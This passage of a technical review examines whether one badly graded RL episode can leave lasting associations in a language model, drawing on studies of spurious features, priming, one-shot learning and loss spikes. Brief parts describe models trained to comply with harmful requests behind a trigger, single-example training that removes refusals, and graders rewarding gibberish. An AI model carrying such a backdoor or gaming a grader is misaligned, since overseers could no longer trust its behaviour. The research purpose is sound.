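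Finally, the formula covers one plain gradient step. Ren notes that it doesn't account for momentum, which Adam uses, and using it over many steps requires the relative similarities to stay fairly stable. He found that they stayed stable for most of training in the digit network, but not in the first epochs.

### Which features a network tends to use

The three features above had equal strength. If the name's value were 2 instead of 1, its weight would fall by 2 and its contribution to a new prompt would be −4, giving a probability of 0.02. With a value of 0.5, the probability would be 0.44. A feature's contribution grows with the square of its strength, so features the network already represents strongly account for more of the update's effect.

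In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A target feature in the prompt determined whether positive or negative text earned the reward, and a spurious feature usually accompanied it. To measure how easily the model could detect each feature, they trained a classifier and counted the bits needed to describe the labels, with fewer bits meaning easier detection. They varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the target.

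| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| The word "film" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |

The last column gives the share of counterexamples in training at which the model earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. The harder the target was to detect, the more counterexamples the model needed. Even 1% amounts to about 500 of the roughly 51,000 episodes in a run. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task and tested one pair of features at a time.

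A single episode has no counterexamples, and in the Alice case the prompt contains no correct feature to find because the bug lies outside it. How well the network already represents each incidental feature then largely determines which one it associates with the episode. A familiar name and a common file format should both be easy to detect.

However, easy detection is not enough. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a much more capable model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from web search and 500 maths problems that benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind during training, then tested the model with the same tag on questions of the other kind. When the factual questions had carried a tag resembling a web-index label, the trained model searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems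 with the tag and 0.9% without it.

When tags resembling code headers were attached to the maths problems, the model did not develop a comparable habit of running code. It had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, so it had learned little about using code that it could associate with the tag. When Yang and colleagues put the code tags on the factual questions instead, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The association formed only when the model was successfully learning a behaviour and the tag's meaning suited that behaviour.

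The effect also required the tag to be paired consistently with search questions. In runs that used a different tag, an instruction about answer format, unnecessary searches on the harder maths problems rose by 21.7 points when all tagged training examples were search questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

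These results suggest that the two features in the Alice episode carry different risks. YAML is naturally connected to editing files, but it appears in many ordinary episodes, so its pairing with the penalty is weak. A name that occurs only once is perfectly paired with the penalty but has no natural connection to any coding action. A rare file format would carry both risks, because it would be connected to editing files and strongly paired with the penalty. No one has tested whether one heavily weighted episode can have the same effect as the thousands of normally rewarded episodes in this experiment.

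Ordinary training can strengthen or weaken a model's use of irrelevant features, depending on whether using them lowers reward. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, found that models trained on questions about videos abruptly began to ignore the video and rely on the wording of the question. Penalizing this reliance worked much better before the change than after it. By contrast, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that one estimate of reliance on irrelevant features fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

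### Where the probability goes after a penalty

A reward tells the model which response to make more likely, but a penalty leaves open what should replace the penalized one. If the model chooses among several actions and receives a penalty for action y, its raw scores z change by

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +s\,p_v \quad \text{for every other action } v$$

where s is the learning rate times the size of the advantage and p is the probability before the update. (This simple version applies the step directly to the scores.) *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the corresponding result for tokens in GRPO: each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest alternative gains most.

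The table applies this rule with s = 2, as in the episode above, to a policy with four possible actions.

| Action | Before | After a penalty for editing | After a penalty for rewriting | After a reward for rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ask a question | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Rewrite it from scratch | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Refuse | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

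Penalizing the rewrite makes the model more likely to edit the YAML file than before, and less than half as likely to refuse. Penalizing the usual edit mainly makes it ask more questions. Neither penalty makes refusal much more common, because refusal started out unlikely.

Ren calls this concentration on already likely responses the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the penalized response was unlikely and one alternative already dominates. In reinforcement learning the model samples its own responses, so the penalized ones tend to be fairly likely, which weakens the effect. An equally strong reward for another response in the same context cancels it. The cancellation weakens as the rewarded and penalized responses diverge, because their later tokens follow different words. In a test with a 16-token vocabulary, training on paired rewards and penalties still made the predictions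 more concentrated, while training on rewards alone made them flatter.

Accounts of the effect in language models differ. *SPS* (2026) describes GRPO training as concentrating probability on dominant tokens, whereas *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* describes penalties as spreading it over many alternatives. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) likewise finds that penalties move probability to other plausible candidates where the model is uncertain. The formula allows both outcomes, since ten equally likely alternatives gain equally, but one that already has most of the probability gets most of the gain. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reduced the squeezing in models that process images and text by shrinking the penalty on answers that were already very unlikely.

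### How similar episodes interfere

The influence formula applies to every episode in a run, so successful episodes can make the penalized action more likely, and penalties can make good actions less likely. Liu and colleagues call this gradient coupling. The effect is strong in agent training because consecutive prompts differ by little more than one new observation and the same few actions recur.

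They first show that GRPO should discourage flawed actions by itself. If the model chooses an action with probability q and the action adds r to the risk of failure, its average contribution to the advantage is

$$q\,r\,(q-1)$$

This is negative for any q between 0 and 1, and strongest at q = 0.5, where it equals −0.25r. At q = 0.9 it is only −0.09r, because most attempts include the action and comparing them reveals little. Steady reinforcement from similar successful episodes can then outweigh the penalty and make the flawed action even more frequent. In their runs, the share of pointless repeated actions that the model chose in at least half of ten trials rose during training, even though repetition was more common in failed attempts.

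Liu and colleagues also argue that squeezing can't explain this persistence. In a model with three actions, they prove that the good action still becomes more likely relative to the flawed ones, so the flawed ones should eventually disappear. If they are right, similar episodes elsewhere in the run strongly affect what happens to an action after an extreme penalty. For example, many successful YAML edits would tend to restore editing, even for a customer who never appears again.

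Penalties interfere with good responses too. Ren sampled eight responses to each of 40 maths questions and made a single update with an enlarged learning rate. For most questions, the correct responses gained more probability when he left the incorrect ones out of the update. Incorrect responses share many steps with correct ones, and a uniform penalty lowers the probability of those shared steps as well. An extreme penalty could therefore weaken several good coding habits at once, and someone who tested only YAML tasks might mistake this for an aversion to YAML.

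### When the result counts as an aversion

A penalty makes particular responses less likely in particular contexts, which is narrower than giving the model an aversion. The model can even learn the content being penalized.

In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, to avoid 2,560 random passwords whenever a prompt began with "regular". He used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. He then trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5% had appeared only as rejected responses. After "reverse", the probability the model gave their tokens peaked at about 4.3%, compared with 3.8% by chance, a relative increase of 13%.

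The model had stored information about text that it had only learned to avoid, and it used some of that information in another context. The effect was small and depended on a special design. Each password appeared 60 times, half of the network stayed frozen for part of the training, and the model practised retrieving the other penalized passwords. One bad episode would probably not reproduce it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid text in the training context while becoming more likely to produce it elsewhere.

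Testing a model only on prompts that resemble its training prompts could miss a change. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the penalty part of DPO had no clear effect on which responses a model moved towards for prompts like those in training, but did affect this for unfamiliar prompts later in training.

If the original response becomes less likely, the model may have lost editing skill in general, started asking questions instead, or learned to avoid either one unusual rewrite or YAML itself. To distinguish these, a tester has to compare YAML with other formats and record what the model does in place of the original response. A model that edits YAML less but rewrites it from scratch more often has changed its method rather than learned to avoid the format.

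## Judging from one-shot learning what a single example can teach

In published work, learning from "one example" can mean anything from a single exposure to thousands of updates on the same item. The results closest to a single exposure are the most relevant to the Alice case.

### What remains after one exposure

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions, going through the full set three times. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the right answers, fell in sudden steps instead of gradually as expected. It dropped from about 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second, and it hardly changed within the later passes. The model seemed to recognize questions it had seen only once.

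Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug in their training library, but other developers reported the same staircase-shaped loss curve with their own training code, whether they trained all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Howard and Whitaker next varied the learning rate within each pass, so that it started low, rose over the first tenth and then declined. If a model can learn from a single exposure, it should learn more from questions it sees at a high learning rate. In the second pass, with the questions in the same order, the loss stayed high for the first questions, fell sharply for those seen at a high rate in the first pass, and rose again for the last ones, seen at a low rate. A software bug is unlikely to produce that pattern.

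Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, a companion report, adds a simpler control using Llama-2-7B. Three passes over 5,000 coding samples produced the sudden drops in loss, but one pass over 15,000 different samples did not. With batches of eight, a pass over 5,000 samples takes 625 updates. The effect of seeing a sample once therefore had to last through roughly 625 updates, nearly all on other samples, to lower the loss when the model saw that sample again.

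A lower loss on a repeated question shows only that the model recognizes it. Howard and Whitaker also saw an effect on unseen questions, where the loss rose during the second pass because the model had become overconfident. However, the whole dataset contributed to that change, and in another run accuracy on unseen questions kept improving while the loss on them got worse. They speculate that a model that learns this fast might remember a single exception to a common pattern, when the exception should only have weakened the pattern slightly. This is close to the worry about Alice, but they didn't test it.

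*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) measured how long the traces of a training example last. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family on ordinary instructions, occasionally replacing one sample with an invented paragraph. One such paragraph claimed that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. They tracked how well the model predicted the odd keywords, such as "Uranus" and "79". When the paragraph appeared once every 1,200 updates, in varied wording, the model's predictions of these keywords improved after each presentation, and the improvement lasted until the next one.

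The model saw the invented paragraphs ten times at the start of training and never again. It forgot them quickly at first, but the forgetting levelled off, and the model could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 updates later. It forgot sensible paragraphs with the same keywords faster, and also scrambled versions of the invented ones. So memories lasted longest when the text made sense as language but contradicted what the model already knew.

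Sun and colleagues also compared the direction of the weight changes. The changes from the invented paragraphs and from ordinary training had a cosine similarity of only 0.003, as expected for two unrelated directions among billions of weights, which are nearly perpendicular. The changes from two successive blocks of ten presentations had a similarity of 0.88. Ordinary training thus did almost nothing to reverse the memory. The name Alice kept its weight in the three-weight model for a similar reason.

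These experiments make it plausible that one bad episode could leave a trace that lasts through the rest of a run. But they gave the single text unusual prominence, because most runs used batches of two and the invented paragraph made up half of the batch. In an RL batch of 1,000 episodes with group normalization, the Alice attempt accounts for only about 0.7% of the total squared advantages.

### How a word spreads beyond its text

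The concern about Alice is that something from the episode will affect the model's responses to unrelated prompts, since merely recognizing an old training text does little harm. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough measurements of such spreading in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to scrambled words.

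Sun and colleagues tested each text in a separate experiment. The text replaced one of the eight samples in a batch for 20 batches in a row, or 40 if the model was otherwise training on Wikipedia. They then gave the model unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword and measured how likely the keyword was to come next.

One text began with a false claim about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It described the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The text had given no reason to connect the colour with any of these. Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology for how one experience influences the response to a later one.

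They measured memorization and priming separately. If k is the keyword, c is the part of the text that leads up to it, and T₁ to Tₙ are the test sentences, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}, \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}$$

The memorization score compares the keyword's probability in the original context before and after training. The priming score makes the same comparison, averaged over the test sentences. A score of 1 means no change.

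A high ratio does not always mean a visible change in behaviour. If the probability of "vermilion" for sand rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, but the model still almost never gives that answer. A few sentences can also account for most of the average. If the ratio is 1,000 for one sentence in ten and 1 for the rest, the priming score is about 101. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled the model's continuations and confirmed that it used the keyword more often when scores were higher. The keyword often replaced an answer the model had previously been confident in, such as grey for sand.

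The study compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it, to see which best predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability that the model had given the keyword in its original context. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern held for the PaLM 2, Llama and Gemma model families. Rewriting the texts to make the keyword less surprising (the "stepping-stone" method) reduced the priming, which suggests that surprise is one of its causes.

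Twenty presentations are far more than one episode would get, but in runs where the text appeared once every 20 batches, the relation between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations. The ordinary batches in between did not erase it.

A text about vermilion raised the word's probability in sentences about colours and, to a much smaller extent, in sentences about jobs or countries. If the effects of reinforcement learning episodes spread in a similar way, a bad episode involving YAML would be more likely to affect how a model handles other configuration files than how it writes an email.

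Over the first five updates on a text, PaLM 2 showed more priming for texts that it memorized more strongly, but Llama and Gemma showed no such link. A version of PaLM 2 with additional instruction training also differed from the original, so architecture alone can't explain the differences. A tester therefore can't infer from a model's recall of an episode how much the episode has affected its responses to other prompts, and has to measure the two separately. Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism behind priming.

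### From vermilion to Alice

Priming is the closest measured effect to an incidental feature spreading from one training item. Each text was a single item, the test sentences were new, and the keyword appeared where it did not logically belong. Priming still differs from the Alice case in several ways.

In these experiments, the model learned to write the keyword, so each update directly raised the keyword's probability. Alice's name appears only in the prompt, which the model does not learn to write. A better match for "vermilion" is an unusual word or action in the agent's own response, such as a call to an obscure software library.

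Even then, a penalty would make that word less likely, while priming results from training that makes a word more likely. The experiments are therefore more informative about an episode that mistakenly earns +100 than about one that earns −100. After a false reward, a model might start using the obscure library in other tasks. Nobody has measured whether suppressing a surprising word once also suppresses it in unrelated contexts.

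Sun and colleagues chose texts written by someone else, which could contain words to which the model gave very low probability. In reinforcement learning the model samples its own words, so most of them are unsurprising, but long responses still contain exceptions. If tokens below the surprise threshold together have a 0.1% chance at each position, a 2,000-token response will contain about two. Any priming from an extreme episode would probably start from those tokens.

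The updates also differed in size. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, about 17 times the rate of 0.000003 that Miahi and Belilovsky used for reinforcement learning. If the text's gradient is as long as each of the other seven in its batch and unrelated to them, it is about 0.35 times as long as the whole batch's gradient. By the earlier estimates for Adam, one presentation then moves a typical weight by about 0.35 learning rates, or 0.000018. The −100 episode, in a batch of 1,000 without normalization or clipping, moves a typical weight by about three learning rates, or 0.000009.

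By this rough comparison, one presentation of a text moves the weights about twice as far as the unprotected extreme episode, and about 70 times as far as the same episode with group normalization. A surprising text probably has a larger gradient than its neighbours, which would widen the gap. With a batch of 100 episodes instead of 1,000, the unprotected episode would move the weights farther than the text does, since it could then move a typical weight by nearly 0.00003. Three presentations were enough for priming, and an extreme episode could produce an update of comparable size in a run with small batches and no safeguards, but not in a standard GRPO run.

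The most important difference is that Sun and colleagues measured content rather than dispositions. A model that calls sand vermilion has a wrong belief about sand, or at least uses the wrong word for its colour, but it has not come to like vermilion. Testing dispositions would require offering the model a choice, for example between a vermilion design and an equally suitable blue one, and checking whether it favours or avoids vermilion across many tasks.

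### One example that restores refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful material can remove a model's disposition to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tried to restore it with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a brief refusal. They trained each damaged model on that example for ten passes, or about ten updates.

The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that the models complied with. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions and answers caused the damage.

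| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After the one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

All three models ended up refusing slightly more often than they had originally. The repair hardly affected other skills. For example, Llama kept its score of 98.3 on a database task it had learned during a separate round of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had to use ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer.

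The result shows that about ten updates on one item can change a disposition across topics that the item doesn't mention. It is the strongest evidence of this kind, but the task was unusually easy because all three models had learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, and the example only had to restore that tendency. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of safety examples lie mostly along a few directions, and that the main ones point almost directly against the gradients of harmful examples. Training on a refusal of one harmful request therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on a refusal of any other.

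A model could learn an aversion to Alice from a single episode only if the gradients for declining her requests resembled one another much more than they resembled the gradients for declining Maria's. On this evidence, a single episode is more likely to shift an existing general tendency, such as caution, than to attach that tendency to a name.

Zhang and colleagues also used an algorithm to search 256 candidates for the example that best restored the original refusals without harming the model's other skills, whereas a grader bug affects an episode by accident. Their updates were large too. At their learning rate of 0.00002, ten steps in the same direction can move a weight by 0.0002 under Adam, about 20 times as far as the unprotected −100 episode would.

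Zhang and colleagues also trained some models to comply with harmful requests mainly when a particular trigger was present. With the trigger present, the single example reduced Llama's compliance from 92.7% to 0%, even though the example didn't contain the trigger. The link between the trigger and compliance had no visible effect once the general tendency to refuse was strong enough. A weak aversion to Alice might disappear in the same way under later training that rewards the model for helping everyone.

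Training on a single example can weaken a model's dispositions as well as restore them. Researchers have used reinforcement learning on a single prompt to reduce refusals across many categories of harmful request.

### One maths problem and thousands of updates

One-example reinforcement learning uses an algorithm similar to the one in the Alice case, but with many more updates. Wang and colleagues reported a MATH500 score of 73.6% after about 16,000 updates on one problem. With another problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, the score reached 53.8% after 20 steps, 69.8% after 60 and 74.0% after 1,860. About nine tenths of the gain thus came in the first 60 steps, but those steps included 480 updates and used more than 60,000 responses to the same problem.

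Much of the early gain came from a change in format. The grader looked for the final answer inside a "boxed" notation, which the model used in about 60% of its test responses before training and 97% after 60 steps. To measure the effect of format, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for using the box, whether or not the answer was correct. This raised the score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% on the same measure when they rewarded correct answers. Training for 20 steps with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, gave 63.4%.

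A habit from one prompt had therefore spread to hundreds of others. But the grader rewarded only answers it could find in the box, so the box was not incidental. The habit also existed before training and was useful on every test problem. An aversion to Alice would not have existed before training or been useful on every test problem.

Other features of the training responses did not spread beyond the training problem. After about 1,400 steps, the model began to answer the sail problem with a correct calculation surrounded by unintelligible text in several languages. The grader still gave these answers full marks. At step 1,860, when the training responses had become largely gibberish, the model still answered the test problems readably and scored 74.0%.

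This is some of the best evidence against easy spreading, but it is limited because the reward gave the gibberish little direct reinforcement, since nearly all the responses to the sail problem were correct by that stage. The term that encourages varied output may have produced much of the gibberish.

Late training on the sail problem also resembles the normalized Alice case, because the reward signal came almost entirely from occasional failures among successes. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason training continued to have an effect. Between steps 100 and 1,540, the model's average score on six maths tests rose by 3.4 percentage points. Repeated penalties for lone failures on one prompt evidently didn't damage the model's general maths ability, though nobody checked whether it had become averse to problems about wind or sails.

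Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader has the wrong answer, which is in effect a repeated grader bug. The original answer key for the sail problem gave 12.8, which is slightly inaccurate. They replaced that answer with other values and recorded the best MATH500 score in each run.

| Answer that earned the reward | Did the model learn to give it? | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
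| 12.8 (original key) | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guessed it) | Yes | 57.0% |
| A large number the model never guessed | No | 64.4% |

Rewarding the wrong answer 4 taught the model to give that answer and left it less accurate on other problems than giving no usable reward did. It still did better than the untrained model's 36.0%, probably because it had also learned the format. False rewards on a single prompt can therefore do harm beyond that prompt if they recur for long enough. Wang and colleagues measured a general loss of accuracy, which is different from an attraction to something in the problem.

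*Mirage or Method* helps explain when one-example training works. It compares models by whether they could already solve a task at least once in several attempts. Qwen2.5-7B was already strong at maths by this measure, and 300 steps of training on one selected problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 65.2%, close to the 71.0% it reached with a full training set. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at maths. Its score fell slightly, from 32.5% to 30.3%, after training on one problem, but rose to 38.6% with the full set.

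Existing ability explains Qwen's gains from one example better than memorized test questions do. Qwen may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete many of them from partial text. But one example also raised its score from 27.2% to 69.2% on a set of reasoning tasks that showed no sign of such leakage.

In the same study, when the model could occasionally solve a logic puzzle before training, practising that puzzle quickly improved its accuracy on it and on others of the same type, but not on other types. The model could not learn from puzzles it never solved at first.

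An agent already knows how to decline a task, ask a question or convert a file to another format, so an extreme episode would only have to make it do one of these more often when YAML is present and not otherwise. The puzzle results suggest that this change would mostly stay within tasks like the original one, even after hundreds of updates.

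## Judging from reward and loss spikes whether the effect lasts

An extreme episode is one update among thousands, so any change it makes lasts only if the rest of training doesn't undo it. Many similar disturbances occur naturally in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The loss or the gradient suddenly jumps, and then ordinary training continues.

Researchers who study these spikes mostly record the training loss, benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the average loss. An aversion would hardly affect these averages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters whose training loss was about 0.9 and typically fluctuated by about 0.01. If one token in 10,000 followed the name Alice, and the loss on those tokens rose by 1, the average would rise by 0.0001. A return to normal loss is therefore good evidence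 against lasting general damage but very weak evidence against a lasting association.

### What a gradient spike leaves behind

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, tracked gradients during the first 1,000 updates of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted a weight's gradient as a spike if it was more than 50 times its average size. Some gradients were up to 1,000 times larger than usual, though the loss bumps that came with them were easy to overlook. Setting the spiked gradients to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model lowered its final perplexity, so some of the harm from spikes had lasted to the end of training. But the run contained many spikes, so the experiment doesn't show how long the harm from any one of them lasted.

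A spike also disturbs Adam's running averages of the gradient (the first moment) and of its square (the second moment). Huang and colleagues simulated random gradients with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, then inserted a single gradient of 10 at step 30. The first moment took about 50 steps to recover, and the second was still inflated when the simulation ended at step 200.

As in the earlier calculations, an inflated second moment shrinks later updates for a while, including any that would correct the spike's effect. By Adam's formulas, an ordinary step in this simulation falls to about 18% of its normal size just after the spike and is still at about 44% at step 200. Much of this reduction comes from the spike's timing, because at step 30 the second moment averages over few earlier gradients. Late in a long run with the same β₂ of 0.999, the spike would cut ordinary steps only to about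 72% of their normal size.

The −100 episode is a much smaller disturbance than this. In a batch of 1,000 episodes without normalization or clipping, its gradient was about three times as long as an ordinary batch's. This spike shrinks later steps by about 0.5% if β₂ is 0.999, and by nearly a fifth for a few dozen updates if β₂ is 0.95. Either way, later training could still correct the episode's effect at close to the normal speed.

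The zeroing experiment doesn't test whether slower correction does harm, because removing a spiked gradient removes both its direct change to the weights and its effect on the second moment. A direct test would keep the weight change, restore the second moment to its earlier value and measure whether the change then fades faster. Huang and colleagues did not run this test. Their optimizer resets both moments at regular intervals and outperformed Adam, but it also shrinks spiked gradients, so we can't tell whether the resets contributed to the improvement.

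### Whether the data or the optimizer causes spikes

If a single unusual text could cause a spike by itself, pretraining spikes would closely resemble an extreme episode. Researchers disagree about how much the data contribute to these spikes.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 language models, describes finding many texts with long repeated sequences in the batches where spikes occurred. Excluding such sequences from the loss removed many gradient spikes but not all. The same sequence could set off a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. It also turned up in batches without spikes.

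In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tried removing the triggers of loss spikes. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, they skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state, but more spikes soon followed. Excluding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. They conclude that the weights and the optimizer state make a model prone to spikes, and that individual texts only set them off. They used unusually high learning rates to provoke spikes, so the finding may not fully apply to ordinary runs.

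In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a 162-million-parameter model failed on a fragile combination of words during a spike. It had to complete "Command" as "Commandery" but put nearly all its probability on the ending "ible", for a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7, but changing other words in the passage had a similar effect. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to associate the failure with "Command".

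In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimizer itself can cause loss spikes. They produced spikes while minimizing ½θ², a function with one weight and no training data. As training succeeds, the gradients and the second moment shrink, which enlarges the effective step until it overshoots the minimum. The gradients then rise, but the second moment reacts slowly and at first keeps falling, so the overshoot gets worse. Once the second moment catches up, the steps shrink and the loss recovers. On this account, the inflated second moment in the SPAM simulation also ends a spike.

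Bai and colleagues found that lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent in a 187-million-parameter language model. A lower β₂ doesn't eliminate them, since Chen and colleagues and the K2-Horizon developers both had spikes at 0.95.

The evidence best fits an interaction between the data and the training state. Near step 199,555 of one phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted from a saved copy of the model at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within a few steps. When they restarted from step 196,000 instead, the run passed that point without a spike, although new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, likewise attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state.

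The Alice episode has a much simpler cause, a grader bug that produces the −100 regardless of the optimizer's state. Pretraining spikes are therefore a poor guide to how such an episode arises, but they are more useful as evidence of what happens to a model afterward.

### Which spikes heal

*Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which last longer and can push benchmark scores towards chance. All the spikes in the *COPUS* (2026) training runs were narrow and subsided without intervention.

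K2-Horizon provides the most detailed spike counts. Its developers mark the start of a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. They sometimes abandoned a stretch of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, so some spikes are not part of the finished model's history. In the table, a rollback is a restart that went back more than 250 updates.

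| Run | Spikes in the finished model's history | Spikes in abandoned stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The six finished models had 977 spikes in total and still performed competitively with other open models of their size. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of the spikes that remained in the model's history lasted four steps or fewer. But the developers had removed some of the worst spikes by rolling back the run. In one abandoned stretch, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still elevated when the stretch ended, more than 400 steps after the spike began. The remaining spikes therefore make recovery look easier than it would have been without rollbacks.

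After a late spike, the model has fewer updates left to recover. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same institute, reports that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, only 43% to 67% came that early.

A spike can also have a lasting effect even if the training loss recovers. Bai and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find marked items in sequences. After some spikes, both the training loss and the loss on unseen sequences resumed their decline. After others, the training loss recovered but the loss on unseen sequences stopped improving. After a third group, the loss on unseen sequences fell rapidly, so the disturbance had helped. Sometimes neither loss recovered. Every update used all 1,800 training sequences, so no single example could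 have caused these differences.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden rises in a chemistry model's loss that further training did not reverse. The rises could not be traced to any particular training example, and they appeared under several random orderings of the data. Reordering parts of the network and lowering β₂ prevented them.

### How reinforcement learning runs collapse

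Reinforcement learning can cause its own form of lasting damage, in which reward falls and the model's responses become repetitive or incoherent. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small language-model agents on simple games. The agents reasoned in varied ways about each game at first but later repeated fixed phrases, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap.

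The spread of rewards typically fell before the gradient spiked. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, an agent trained with PPO was performing almost optimally when the spread of its rewards dropped sharply at step 40. Its average reward collapsed at about step 90, when the gradient also spiked. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, reward peaked at step 120 and the gradient spiked at step 170. Wang and colleagues report that recovery was unlikely after the gradient spiked.

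The gradient spike was probably a late symptom of a problem that had built up over many episodes, rather than the cause of permanent damage. The agents had already been losing variety for 50 to 100 steps before it. The Frozen Lake agent also did not collapse when Wang and colleagues trained it only on the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards, which supports a gradual cause. The runs contained no grader bug, and nobody tested the collapsed agents for aversions.

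A few tokens can set off a collapse in training. Training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, the probabilities usually differed by about 0.001, but occasionally the first was above 0.4 and the second about 0.01. The developers found that collapse often began with only a few such tokens in a response, or even one, and that strictly filtering these cases prevented it.

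*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines what happens after such a token. The experiments reused older responses, which sometimes contained tokens the current model would almost never write. Excluding only those tokens from the update did not prevent collapse. The harm came mainly from the text after them, because the model was learning to continue a passage it would no longer produce.

Rare tokens can also produce large updates despite the limit on advantages. The update multiplies a token's advantage by its probability ratio, and PPO's clipping doesn't limit how far this ratio can rise for a penalized token. If the token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02 since the model wrote it, the ratio is 20 and the Alice attempt's advantage of −2.47 counts as −49 for that token. In a 2,000-token response, this still gives the token only as much weight as 20 others. A rise from one in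 a million to one in a hundred would give a ratio of 10,000, enough to outweigh the rest of the response. *SimpleTIR* (2025) identifies these ratios as a main source of gradient spikes in agents that use tools over several turns. A single failed episode could therefore cause a spike even with group normalization, but because of the ratio rather than the −100.

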